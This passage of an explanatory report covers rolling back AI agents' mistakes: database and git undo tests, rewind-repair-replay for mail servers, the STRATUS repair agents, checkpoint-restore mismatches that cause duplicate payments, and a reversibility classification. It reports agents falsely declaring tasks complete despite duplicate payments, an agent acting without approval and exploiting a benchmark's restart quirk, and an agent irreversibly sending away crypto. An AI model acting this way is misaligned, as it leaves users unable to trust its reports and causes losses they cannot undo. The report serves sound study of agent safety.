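In 12 of the experiment's 48 observations, there was nothing to recover because the saved copy was unavailable and the system withheld the agent's edit. The four test files differed only in character set and line endings, so "4 of 4" is close to one result checked four times. Restoring an entire old file must remove whatever people have added since, so the erased work was expected. The experiment confirms that the three methods behave as designed on simple text, but it can't show how often edits overlap in real projects.

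Most of the coding agents described earlier restore whole files, so their users face the risk in the table's second column. Aider's users have a better option for reversing one older edit. Aider commits each edit separately, and git's revert command uses this kind of merge to reverse a single commit.

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six existing agent tools for git and SQLite, a small database system that keeps its data in a file. They tried 16 scenarios with two sets of test data each, for a total of 32 observations. A complete repeat gave the same results.

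In one scenario, the agent made a commit and then a contributor made another. The usual way to undo a commit is to move the project's history back by one step. In both trials, this removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stayed on the disk. As with Alison and Brian, the command reversed whatever came last. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented the mistake in both trials, but left the agent's commit for someone to deal with.

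The same undo method worked in both trials where nothing followed an ordinary commit. However, when the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo restored the files but not git's record that a merge was in progress.

In one of the database tests, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the test then undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This returned the database exactly to its original state but also deleted the new row. A test that only compares the restored state with the starting state would count this as a success. Waghmare and Sufi therefore argue that a recovery test should measure both whether the mistake is gone and whether later legitimate work is still there.

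For changes to existing rows, they used a conditional reverse update, which puts the old value back only if the row still contains what the agent wrote. It restored the right value in both trials where nobody else had changed anything and in both where someone had changed a different row. When someone had since changed the same row, it left the newer value alone. SQLite's own rollback command could not undo the agent's change in any of these cases, because the tool made the change permanent before returning a result.

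In these tests, all the later changes were finished before recovery began, so the results don't show what happens if a colleague saves a file during the rollback. The researchers also chose the scenarios to test particular claims about recovery and supplied the recovery procedures themselves. They don't estimate how often such procedures would work in practice.

A conditional reverse update would suit Ines's customer table much better than restoring a snapshot. She could add the deleted column back, fill in the old work numbers, and restore the old home number wherever the current one is still what the agent wrote. Customers who have since given the shop a new number would keep it, and the recent orders would be unaffected. She would need a copy of both columns from before the agent's change, and she would have to write the update herself or find someone who can.

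## How have operators undone mistakes in whole computer systems?

A conditional reverse update works when someone knows which rows went wrong, but the operator of a large service often doesn't. A faulty upgrade may damage thousands of accounts in ways nobody has listed, while users keep working. In the early 2000s, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford built a form of undo for this situation.

### Fast repair instead of fewer failures

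Their research program, recovery-oriented computing, ran from 2001 to 2006, according to the project page *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*. *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (Fox, 2002) describes hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved". Fox cites two surveys, of the telephone network and of large internet services, in which operator error caused more than half of all outages. Other estimates from the period are as low as about 20%.

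The program's main argument rests on a standard formula:

Availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

MTTF, the mean time to failure, is how long a system runs on average before it fails. MTTR, the mean time to recovery, is how long it takes on average to get the system working again. Suppose a service runs for 1,000 hours between failures and each repair takes 10 hours. Its availability is 1,000 / 1,010, or 99.0%. Doubling the time between failures raises this to 2,000 / 2,010, or 99.5%. Halving the repair time has the same effect, because availability depends only on the ratio of the two times. Cutting repairs to six minutes would raise availability to 99.99%. With ten-hour repairs, the service would have to run for more than eleven years between failures to match that.

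Fox adds that customers can check a claim about repair time, whereas hardly any of them can check a disk maker's claim of 120 years between failures. Short outages also do less harm to a company's reputation. eBay had a 280-minute outage in April 2002, and Fox calculates that one six-minute outage a week would have given the same availability without making the news. (Over a year, the short outages would add up to 312 minutes, so the two are only roughly equal.)

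However, the formula measures only whether a system is running, so Ines's ordering system could count as fully available after losing her customers' phone numbers. Restarting a failed program is the quickest repair, but it doesn't bring back lost data. In *Recovery-Oriented Computing*, a review of the research, Ding describes a way to restart only the faulty component. This is about 30 times faster than a full restart, but Ding notes that it can hardly ever fix corrupted stored data or wrong settings. The researchers developed undo for those problems.

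### Rewind, repair, replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built undo for an email store, the server that receives an organization's mail and lets people read and file it. Suppose the operator installs a spam filter at 9:00 that wrongly discards every message with an invoice attached, and notices at 11:00. Restoring a snapshot from 8:55 would remove the filter, but also two hours of everyone's mail. Brown and Patterson's method has three steps:

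1. **Rewind.** The operator returns the whole server, from the operating system to the mailboxes, to its state at 8:55.
2. **Repair.** The operator corrects the filter. Any other change is possible too, even replacing the mail software.
3. **Replay.** The undo system repeats everything that users and outside senders have asked of the server since 8:55, this time on the repaired server.

Rewinding restores all the stored data at once, because reversing individual changes would require knowing what the fault had damaged. Replay repeats the requests instead of copying the data from 9:00 to 11:00, because that data reflects the faulty filter and would overwrite the repair.

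Databases also replay logs after a crash, but this relies on every logged change having the same result as before, so operators can't make a repair between restoring and replaying. Restoring and replaying is enough for a fault that happens once by chance, but the University of Washington course notes *undo & selective replay* point out that something has to change when a fault recurs under the same conditions.

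Brown and Patterson recorded the requests by placing a proxy, a program that passes requests along, between the users and the mail server. The proxy turned each request into a "verb", which recorded what the user wanted, such as moving a certain message to a certain folder, rather than which bytes changed on the disk. A verb therefore still made sense after the operator had replaced the software. The system had 13 types of verb, one for delivering a message and 12 for actions such as fetching, copying and deleting. It also ran users' requests from these verbs in normal operation, so that bugs in the replay code would show up before an emergency.

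Mail programs often refer to a message by its position in a folder. If the corrected filter lets two more invoices through, "delete message 5" may delete the wrong message, the same problem as with the line numbers in Ines's file. Brown and Patterson therefore gave each message a permanent identifier, which the verbs use instead. Each verb also has a test for whether it can swap places with another, like the conflict test in DistEdit. Two deliveries can swap, because nobody relies on the exact order in which mail arrives, but a delivery can't swap with a request to read the inbox, because it may change what the user sees.

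| Event between 9:00 and 11:00 | After restoring the 8:55 snapshot | After rewind, repair and replay |
|---|---|---|
| The filter discards an invoice | Invoice still missing | Invoice delivered |
| A user files a new message in a folder | Message gone | Message back in that folder |
| A user reads a message that the corrected filter rejects | Message gone | Message gone, with a note explaining why |
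| A user replies to another company | Reply still sent | Reply still sent |

### Messages that people had already seen

The third row was the hardest to design for, because the repair changes something a user remembers. Whenever a user reads mail, the undo system stores a hash of what it showed them. During replay, it compares that hash with what the same request returns now, ignoring new messages and differences in order. If a message the user saw is missing or altered, the system puts a note with an apology and an explanation in the mailbox. Brown and Patterson expected users to accept this, since virus filters already replaced messages with similar notes.

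Replay can also change a message that a user has already acted on. Someone who deleted a message because of its contents, for example, may no longer want it deleted if the contents change. The system therefore cancels the deletion, tells the user and leaves the decision to them.

Similar reasoning applies to errors. If a user tried to create a folder with an illegal name, saw the error and chose another name, replay doesn't try the illegal name again, even if the repaired server would accept it. When the server rejects incoming mail, the sender immediately gets a notice that delivery has failed but the server will keep trying, typically for four hours. If the operator fixes the fault within that time, replay delivers the message. After the final rejection, the system no longer delivers it, because the sender may already have responded in some other way.

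### What it cost, and whether operators could use it

Brown and Patterson tested the system with simulated traffic from 10,000 users at the busiest time of day. It lengthened sessions by between 62 milliseconds (for a session that did nothing) and 484 milliseconds (for a typical session of reading mail). After correcting for a bug that had inflated the log, they estimated it would grow by 0.45 GB a day per 1,000 users, so a 120 GB disk could hold three weeks of requests for all 10,000.

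Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mainly because the system copied files in a way that let the operator reverse the rewind. The storage device's built-in restore took eight seconds but destroyed all later snapshots. Replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so half an hour of requests took about 23 minutes. Meanwhile, new mail waited in a queue, and users could read their mailboxes but not change them. At that replay speed, an operator who noticed a fault after six busy hours would need more than four and a half hours to replay them.

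The 2003 paper includes no tests with human operators. *Undo* (Brown, 2003), a set of slides from June of that year, reports a survey of people who ran email systems. The 68 responses suggested that undo could help with most of their tasks and problems. Laboratory trials were about to start. Brown, Chung and Kakes then tested the tool with human participants. *Experience with Evaluating Human-Assisted Recovery Processes* reports that it made the service more dependable, though parts of its behavior needed improvement.

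### What replay demands of an application

Replay preserves later work without anyone having to list what the fault damaged, but it works only for some applications. Brown gives three requirements. The application's state has to be in one place, or at least visible to the undo system. The undo system has to be able to intercept all of the application's output and match it to the request that caused it. The output also has to stay provisional for a while, so that the operator can still cancel or change it, unless discrepancies don't matter to the people who see them. Email meets these requirements fairly well, but Brown lists missile launch control among the applications that are a poor fit.

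Users also have to reach the application through a limited set of well-defined requests, or the proxy can't turn their actions into verbs. The email-specific part of the system took one person about two months of work, and another application would need its own.

With such a system, Ines could rewind her customer table to the moment before the agent merged the phone columns, leave out the merge, and replay the orders that have come in since. She would get both the phone numbers and the orders back without comparing rows. However, the proxy would need to be running before the agent started, and it would have to keep the replayed orders from charging customers' cards again.

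### STRATUS: undo for agents that repair cloud services

In *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), AI agents do the operator's job. One agent detects failures in a cloud service, another diagnoses them, a third attempts repairs without human approval, and an undo agent reverses the attempts that don't work.

Each time the repair agent changes something, STRATUS puts a record on a stack with the action, the object it changed and that object's earlier state. To undo an attempt, the undo agent takes the records off the stack, latest first, and restores each object, a method called linear undo. The services run on Kubernetes, a platform that manages programs across many machines. Operators describe the state they want, and Kubernetes adjusts the service until it matches, so the undo agent can reverse many changes by giving Kubernetes the old description.

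STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair by calculating a severity score before and after it:

Severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete crash has infinite severity. An attempt may contain up to 20 commands. STRATUS keeps the changes if severity afterward is the same or lower; otherwise, the undo agent reverses them. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 15 to 22 while a program is switched off for an upgrade, then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty upgrade raises severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS reverses it, which returns severity to 15. Severity can thus rise during an attempt, but after each attempt it is never higher than when STRATUS first detected the failure.

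That guarantee assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. To support the first assumption, STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems.

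STRATUS, using the model GPT-4o, was tested on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures. It was also tested without undo and without retries.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries, each starting from the state the last one left | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries, each after undoing the last one | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

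The best competing agent solved 6 of the 13. On ITBench, a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved 50% and the benchmark's own agent solved 9%. But in eight of the ITBench problems, STRATUS took advantage of the simulated fault disappearing when the affected programs restarted. Chen and colleagues note that this may not work in reality, where a wrong setting would remain after a restart.

The comparison between retrying with and without undo is better evidence because everything else stayed the same. It suggests that failed repairs make the next repair harder and that undo prevents this. However, it covers only 13 problems and a model from 2024, and a model that succeeds more often on the first attempt would gain less from undo. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, recommends safety rules that allow rollback of agents' actions, but it cites only the STRATUS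 study in support.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, object that people can check STRATUS's recovery path only after the actions have run. STRATUS also has no replay step. If a failed repair causes a shop to lose orders for five minutes, undo can get the shop working again, but customers have to resubmit those orders.

### Do the older assumptions hold for AI agents?

Brown and Patterson replayed only what users had asked for. Operators lost their own changes since the rewind point and had to redo any worth keeping. An agent that changes settings or reorganizes a database is in the operator's position, so this kind of undo would preserve the customers' orders but discard the agent's later good work.

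Replaying the agent's work as well would be difficult. If the log contains Ines's instructions, such as "tidy the folders", the harness has to run the model again, which costs about as much as the first time and may give a different result. If the log contains the agent's tool calls, the harness can repeat them without the model, but the agent chose each call based on earlier results. Once a repair changes one of those results, many later calls may no longer make sense, just as the user's decision to delete a message may not make sense after its text has changed. Starting again from the repaired state will often be simpler.

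The requirement for a limited set of requests is also harder for agents to meet. The email store needed 13 verbs, while an agent with command-line access can write and run any program. An agent limited to a few well-defined tools, such as "change price" or "cancel order", comes much closer to what Brown and Patterson assumed, though its outgoing messages would still have to be provisional.

The older work also assumed that someone would notice a fault fairly soon, which is plausible for email because people complain when their mail stops arriving. STRATUS checks after every attempt, but only for problems that its score measures. Merging two phone columns might not trigger an alert, break a service guarantee or make a machine unhealthy, in which case STRATUS would keep the change. Ines might find out weeks later, when a courier delivering a sofa calls the only number on record and reaches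 an office closed for the weekend. She would then have to work out which of the agent's turns caused the problem to know how far to rewind, and the log might no longer go back that far.

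## What happens when the conversation is rewound but the world is not?

Brown and Patterson's undo system returned a whole mail server to an earlier moment in one step. After an agent is rolled back, three parts of its situation may be at different moments: the conversation, the workspace (the files and programs it works with directly), and outside services' records, such as a bank's list of payments. A harness can usually restore the conversation and at least some of the workspace, but not the bank's list.

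Suppose Ines's agent converts `suppliers.csv` into `suppliers.json`, deletes the original, and pays a fabric supplier a €200 deposit. Ines wants the old file format back, so she rewinds to before the conversion and tells the agent to continue.

| What Ines restores | What the conversation shows | What actually exists | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | No work done yet | New file, no old file, deposit paid | The agent tries to open `suppliers.csv`, which it deleted, and later pays the deposit again |
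| Files only | File converted, deposit paid | Old file, no new file, deposit paid | The agent writes code that reads `suppliers.json`, which is gone |
| Both | No work done yet | Old file, no new file, deposit paid | The agent pays the deposit again |

Claude Code's restore menu lets users restore the conversation, the files, or both, and users may be as unsure as the agent about which state is real. If a file the agent expects is missing, it gets an error message and can look in the folder and correct itself. But an agent that repeats a payment because the conversation was rewound gets no error. Restoring both the conversation and the files gets the files right, but then nothing the agent can see locally suggests that it has already paid.

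### What a mismatch costs

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint in the middle of a task and try again. With GPT-5.4, the agent solved 87.8% of 82 engineering tasks when the system restored both the conversation and the files, 65.9% when it restored only the files, and 43.9% when it restored only the conversation. The same model solved 62.2% without any rewinding, so rewinding only the conversation was considerably worse than not rewinding at all.

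Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, deliberately created mismatches between the conversation and the world. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps backed by a database, and froze each run just after an agent changed the database. They then varied whether the database contained the change and whether the conversation reported success or failure. Two models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5, took over and tried to finish the task.

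| | Change is in the database | Change is not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation reports success | 49% of tasks solved | 28% |
| Conversation reports failure | 38% | 45% |

The agents did better when the conversation was accurate. Restoring only the files puts an agent in the position of the 28% group, because its conversation still describes work that no longer exists. Rewinding only the conversation is closer to the 38% case, although the change is missing from a rewound conversation, whereas the conversation in the 38% case contained a denial of it.

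The mismatch also caused duplicates. In tasks where the change had added a database row, claude-sonnet-5 added the row again in 51.25% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 3.75% after a true report of success. The failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which may have prompted more repeats than simply leaving the change out of the record would have. For gpt-5.5, the results were too uncertain to tell whether the report affected how often it repeated the request.

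In a second experiment, models took over from agents that had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan slot by slot. With the history unedited, the models got 50% of the next few slots right. Accuracy fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the plan. It rose to 66% when they left the mistake visible and added a note giving the correct value. A harness that can't repair the world should probably keep the mistake in the conversation and explain it, though a real harness will often not know the correct value.

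### Why a restored agent pays twice

Many payment services already protect against accidental repeat payments. The customer's software attaches a unique identifier, often called an idempotency key, to each request, and the service stores it with the result. If the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the stored result and doesn't pay again. This suits an ordinary program that resends a request because it never received a reply.

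Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how the protection fails when a harness restores an agent:

1. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a reference number and makes the transfer.
2. The agent then contacts a service that confirms receipts. The service returns a garbled reply, and the agent crashes.
3. The harness restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored conversation contains neither the reference number nor the bank's confirmation.
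4. The agent makes the transfer with a new reference number. The bank finds no earlier request with that number and sends another $500.

Bob now has $1,000, and the bank's records show two valid payments with different references.

An ordinary program can save the identifier and send it again, but a restored model writes the whole request again and may change both the identifier and the wording of the payment note. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output doesn't guarantee the same text, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which output is most likely.

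Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B. The agent made a duplicate transfer in all 10 runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the 10 that did not. The trials used only one model and placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so they show that the failure happens readily under these conditions, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. The researchers also found that rewinding can make a used authorization valid again unless the service keeps its own record of used authorizations.

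The researchers then surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of similar problems in all of them. LangGraph ran tools again when it resumed a workflow, CrewAI sent emails twice, and retries in n8n, a workflow tool, led to repeated charges. No framework guaranteed that an outside action would happen only once. Most of the evidence is complaints in forums and bug trackers, and some of the duplicates had other causes, such as a tool running twice after the user approved it. So the survey is better evidence that duplicates are widespread than that rewinding usually causes them.

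### Would keeping the identifier be enough?

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) defines a duplicated effect as one intended operation that takes effect twice. In its example, the first payment goes through but no confirmation arrives, so the software tries again. In Bob's case, the confirmation did arrive, but the restore then removed it from the agent's record.

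Agents that keep their memory often handle missing confirmations well. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on simulated services where a request appeared to have failed but was still being processed. In 432 cases, the agent retried with the original identifier, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56, the first request had no identifier, and 68% produced a duplicate. The agent made up a new identifier in only two cases, and both produced duplicates. Across the whole study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so a person relying on the agent's final message would rarely learn of it.

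Other evidence is less encouraging. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines agents that write short programs, each of which may change several things before it fails. Trofimov and Novikov replayed 17 such failures with a small model, gpt-oss-20b, and asked it to give each operation an identifier. The identifiers didn't detectably reduce harm, because the model gave repeated operations new ones even though it could still see the earlier attempt. The paper also cites a study of crash recovery in which agents generated new identifiers in 29 of 66 cases.

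Li suggests that the harness assign one identifier to each intended action and use it in place of any new one the model supplies. The harness would have to keep that identifier outside the checkpoint so that it survives a rewind. It would also have to recognize when a differently worded request is for the same action.

ACRFence is a proposed layer between the agent and its tools that would log every irreversible call, including its details and the reply. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and focus on those that show intent, such as the recipient and the amount. If the new call had the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence would return the recorded reply without repeating the action. If it had a different purpose, such as paying another person, ACRFence would block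 it, show the earlier record, and require the agent to explicitly start a new branch.

Zheng and colleagues tested only the problem. They did not build or evaluate ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misclassify calls.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* gives some idea of how hard the comparison would be. Trofimov and Novikov examined 30 harmful recoveries and checked whether each harmful change repeated the content of an earlier successful call. Checking for such repeats would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the recoveries, depending on how strictly the details were compared. But in 30 of the episodes they studied, it would also have matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back into a cart that the agent had just emptied.

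A language model might distinguish such cases better than a fixed rule, but either kind of error would cause harm. If the model misses a repeat, Ines pays the supplier twice. If she owes two deposits of €200 and the model treats the second as a repeat, the agent receives the old confirmation and wrongly tells her that it has paid both.

### Carrying a lesson back

Rewinding the conversation also removes what the agent learned from its mistake. If Ines's agent discovers that the shop's accounting program can't read JSON, and she then rewinds both the files and the conversation, the agent may convert the supplier list to JSON again for the same reasons.

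AgentRewind addresses this by having the agent leave itself a note before it rolls back. The system saves the conversation and the files before each call to the model. The agent has one tool that lists earlier checkpoints and another that returns to one of them. To return, it has to write a note about what it tried and what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the conversation, adds all the notes so far, and lets the agent continue. It reuses the logged results of earlier tool calls instead of running them again, so a payment made before the checkpoint isn't repeated, but one made after it could be.

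Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, their set of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. When an agent submits its work, an automatic check describes the first requirement the work doesn't meet. A run ends when the work passes, or when it fails on the same requirement five times in a row.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% solved | 33.7% |
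| Start over with notes from earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a safety model reviewing every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the difference in tasks solved between AgentRewind and starting over was not statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind solved 83.1% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for starting over.

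The notes made a large difference. Without them, AgentRewind solved only 51.2% of the MettleBench tasks with GPT-5.4, again worse than never rewinding. The safety reviews resemble approval of each action, and with GPT-5.4 they prevented more successes than they produced. But a small model did the reviewing, and these tasks allow recovery from most mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about people approving payments.

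One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalog a set of files, including six deliberately damaged ones that it had to leave unchanged. Agents could go wrong at the cataloging step under all three strategies that lacked safety reviews. The agent that continued had overwritten the damaged files and never recreated them exactly. The agent that started over recovered the files each time but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed in all 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment just before cataloging, kept the repairs, and met all ten requirements after using its note to avoid the setting that had overwritten the files.

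### What if the lesson is wrong?

Only some of what an agent learns remains true after a rollback. In one example, the accounting program still can't read JSON, but the supplier list is no longer in `suppliers.json`. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory designed to separate these two kinds of knowledge. It holds the goal, general facts about the environment, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an explanation of the latest failure. It leaves out the current state, which the agent has to take from the restored checkpoint.

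They tested the method on text simulations of household tasks and science experiments, and on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web and working with files. Across all comparisons, its average success rate was about 1.8 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the best competing method's, depending on the model. On the 271 science tasks, they also tested the method's two parts separately.

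| What the agent keeps or restores | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson, without rollback | 34.0% solved | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Rollback, without the lesson | 35.4% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Both | 36.7% | 76.8% | 79.7% |

The combination did best with all three models, but its lead over rollback alone with Qwen3-14B amounts to only about three tasks.

Yu and colleagues also describe a failure that the memory made worse. An agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it couldn't pick up the cloth because it was already holding a hand towel in its only hand. The simulation returned only "Nothing happens", and the system wrongly recorded that the cloth was impossible to pick up. The fourth rollback returned the agent to a point where its hand was empty, but it picked up the towel again, still avoiding the cloth because of the false record. It ran out of steps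 after nine rollbacks. Because the memory sits outside the checkpoints, rolling back further could not remove the error.

Both systems restore only what they control. Yu and colleagues note that their system can't retract a sent email. In the household and science simulations, their system often restores a state by resetting the environment and repeating the earlier actions. This is harmless in a simulation, but if those actions included a real payment, the system would make it again. A note such as "the deposit is already paid" might stop a restored agent from paying twice, but neither study tested notes for this purpose.

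### Who decides to go back?

In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to rewind and chooses the checkpoint. In Yu and colleagues' system, the agent can only request a rollback, and a reviewer running on the same model approves or rejects it. The reviewer also inspects the work at intervals and can start a rollback that the agent didn't ask for. Neither system involves a person in the decision.

The good results therefore come from agents correcting themselves during a turn, which could reduce the need for a person to interrupt. They don't show that a person who returns after the turn can find the right checkpoint. AgentRewind also had an automatic check that described an unmet requirement after each failed submission. Ines's agent would have no comparable way to learn that some customers had lost a phone number.

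When an agent starts its own rollbacks, the finished work can also be harder to review. The final conversation contains the successful attempt and whatever the agent chose to put in its notes, but not a full record of the abandoned attempts. AgentRewind keeps those in separate log files. If an abandoned attempt included a payment to a supplier, Ines might have to search the logs to find out why the money left her account.

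## Which agent actions cannot be rolled back?

No rollback, and no note to a restored agent, would return the €200 that Ines's agent paid the fabric supplier. To ask for her approval before such actions, a harness first has to recognize them. Waghmare and Sufi proposed a classification for this purpose, based on how far someone can reverse an action. In their account, exact restoration has three requirements:

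1. Something recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The person or agent responsible can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

If Ines's old phone numbers exist only in a backup that the hosting company's staff have to restore, the table change meets the first requirement but not the second.

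### Five classes of action

| Class | When an action belongs to it | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | It changes nothing outside the agent | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | It meets all three requirements | Committing files to a private git repository | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
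| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | It reveals something to outsiders, destroys something for good, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Emailing a customer | Never act without a person's authorization |

Creating a table is compensable rather than reversible, because deleting it doesn't always restore the database exactly. If its rows are numbered automatically, SQLite leaves behind an empty internal table, which most people would accept.

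An action with several effects takes the class of the effect that is hardest to reverse. The classes apply only when the tool does what the agent asked, so they don't cover bugs in the tool.

Waghmare and Sufi treat disclosure strictly, putting any action meant to deliver content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. For Ines's customer, who expects a chair on Friday, a correction an hour later may be good enough, so the rule will sometimes require approval where a mistake would do little harm. The rule is easier to defend when the mistake would be leaking a customer list.

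### Why some effects are so hard to reverse

Disclosed information is hard to take back because the user can't delete other people's copies. Suppose Ines's agent commits a file containing a password to a shared repository on GitHub, a site that hosts git projects. Deleting the file in a later commit leaves the password in the history. Ines can rewrite the history, but GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that the password may survive in colleagues' copies, in forks (copies of the project under other accounts) and in pages the site has cached. A colleague who uploads work from an old copy can put the password back in the repository. Rewriting the history can also draw attention to the password, because anyone with an old copy can compare the two versions and see what was removed.

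GitHub recommends revoking an exposed password first, which may be enough. Revoking it prevents further use but doesn't recover anything somebody copied while it still worked. Some exposed information, such as a customer's home address, can't be revoked.

According to Microsoft's *Recall or replace a sent email*, Outlook can recall a message only if the sender and recipient have work or school accounts in the same organization and the recipient hasn't opened it. That rules out recalling an email sent to Ines's customer. The "undo send" option for personal accounts delays sending by up to 30 seconds so the user can cancel the message before it leaves Outlook.com.

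Whether a bank payment can be canceled largely depends on how far it has gone. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *810 ILCS 5/4A-211*, part of the state's commercial code, a sender can cancel a payment order that a bank has accepted only if the bank agrees or the payment system's rules allow it. Instant payments leave almost no time to cancel before acceptance. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), which govern the Federal Reserve's instant payment network, the recipient's bank must pay out immediately after accepting an order. It can ask for more time before accepting if it has reason to believe that the recipient isn't entitled to the money. Lead Bank's developer documentation states that neither FedNow nor RTP, another US instant payment network, supports reversals, so a sender can only request a return. Card payments and trades are easier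 to reverse, but this depends on institutions that some payment systems lack.

Usually no bank can cancel a cryptocurrency transfer. In February 2026, an AI trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, to a stranger on social media. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, values the holding at $441,000 and says that the agent misunderstood a request for a small donation. Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026) values it at roughly $250,000 and blames a software error that sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens. On either account, a small donation would have been just as irreversible. Classifying actions by reversibility doesn't measure how much is at stake, so an agent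 that makes payments also needs a spending limit.

An agent changing credentials or access can grant too much or remove too much. If it gives a contractor access to the customer table by mistake, Ines can withdraw the access, but she can't retrieve any copies the contractor has made. If it removes her administrator rights, she needs someone else to restore them. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and credentials in R3, along with lost availability and physical changes.

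Lost availability means a service stops working for a while. If the agent takes Ines's website offline for two hours on a Saturday, she may be able to restart it in seconds, but some customers will already have bought chairs elsewhere.

Physical effects are still an unusual concern for AI agents. Anthropic found a cluster of tool calls for moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, although it couldn't tell whether the actions were real or simulated. A robot can return a container to its shelf, but if it drops the container, restoring a checkpoint won't undo the damage.

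### When the same command is reversible only sometimes

Researchers in automated planning, which studies how programs choose sequences of actions, have a definition that takes the circumstances into account. In Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, an action is reversible only relative to a set of states, S. Write s for the state before the action, a[s] for the state after action a, and π for a fixed sequence of further actions. The action is "uniformly reversible" in S if a single π satisfies

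π[a[s]] = s

for every state s in S in which the action is possible.

Suppose action a gives Tom access to the customer table and π removes it. If Tom has no access in any of the states in S, π always restores the earlier state. But if S also includes a state in which he already has access, a changes nothing there, and π then removes access he had before. Whoever undoes a therefore needs to know whether Tom already had access.

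The cost of reversal can also change with time. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, use the example of a shopping agent. Returning a shipped item costs 10 units, and every other action costs 1. If the agent places an order and then wants the item back in the cart, it has to cancel or return the order, search for the item and add it again:

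- Before shipping: 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
- After shipping: 10 + 1 + 1 = 12

A recovery budget for placing the order therefore has to be at least 12, because the item may already have shipped. Even 12 may not be enough, because the item may become unavailable while the agent is adding it to the cart, and the agent then has to search again, possibly many times. Adding an item to the cart is much safer, because the agent can always reverse it for 1 unit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an action may need human approval if its worst-case recovery cost has no acceptable limit.

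Waghmare and Sufi showed that whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends heavily on the circumstances. They typed drafts into test pages, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. Some pages had a plain text box and one had a rich text editor.

| Where the page kept the draft | Reopening the closed tab in Chromium or Firefox | Reopening the closed tab in Safari | Opening the address again in any of the three |
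|---|---|---|---|
| Text box, nothing saved | Full draft | Empty | Empty |
| Text box, saved after every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box, only the first edit saved | Full draft | First edit only | First edit only |
| Rich text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

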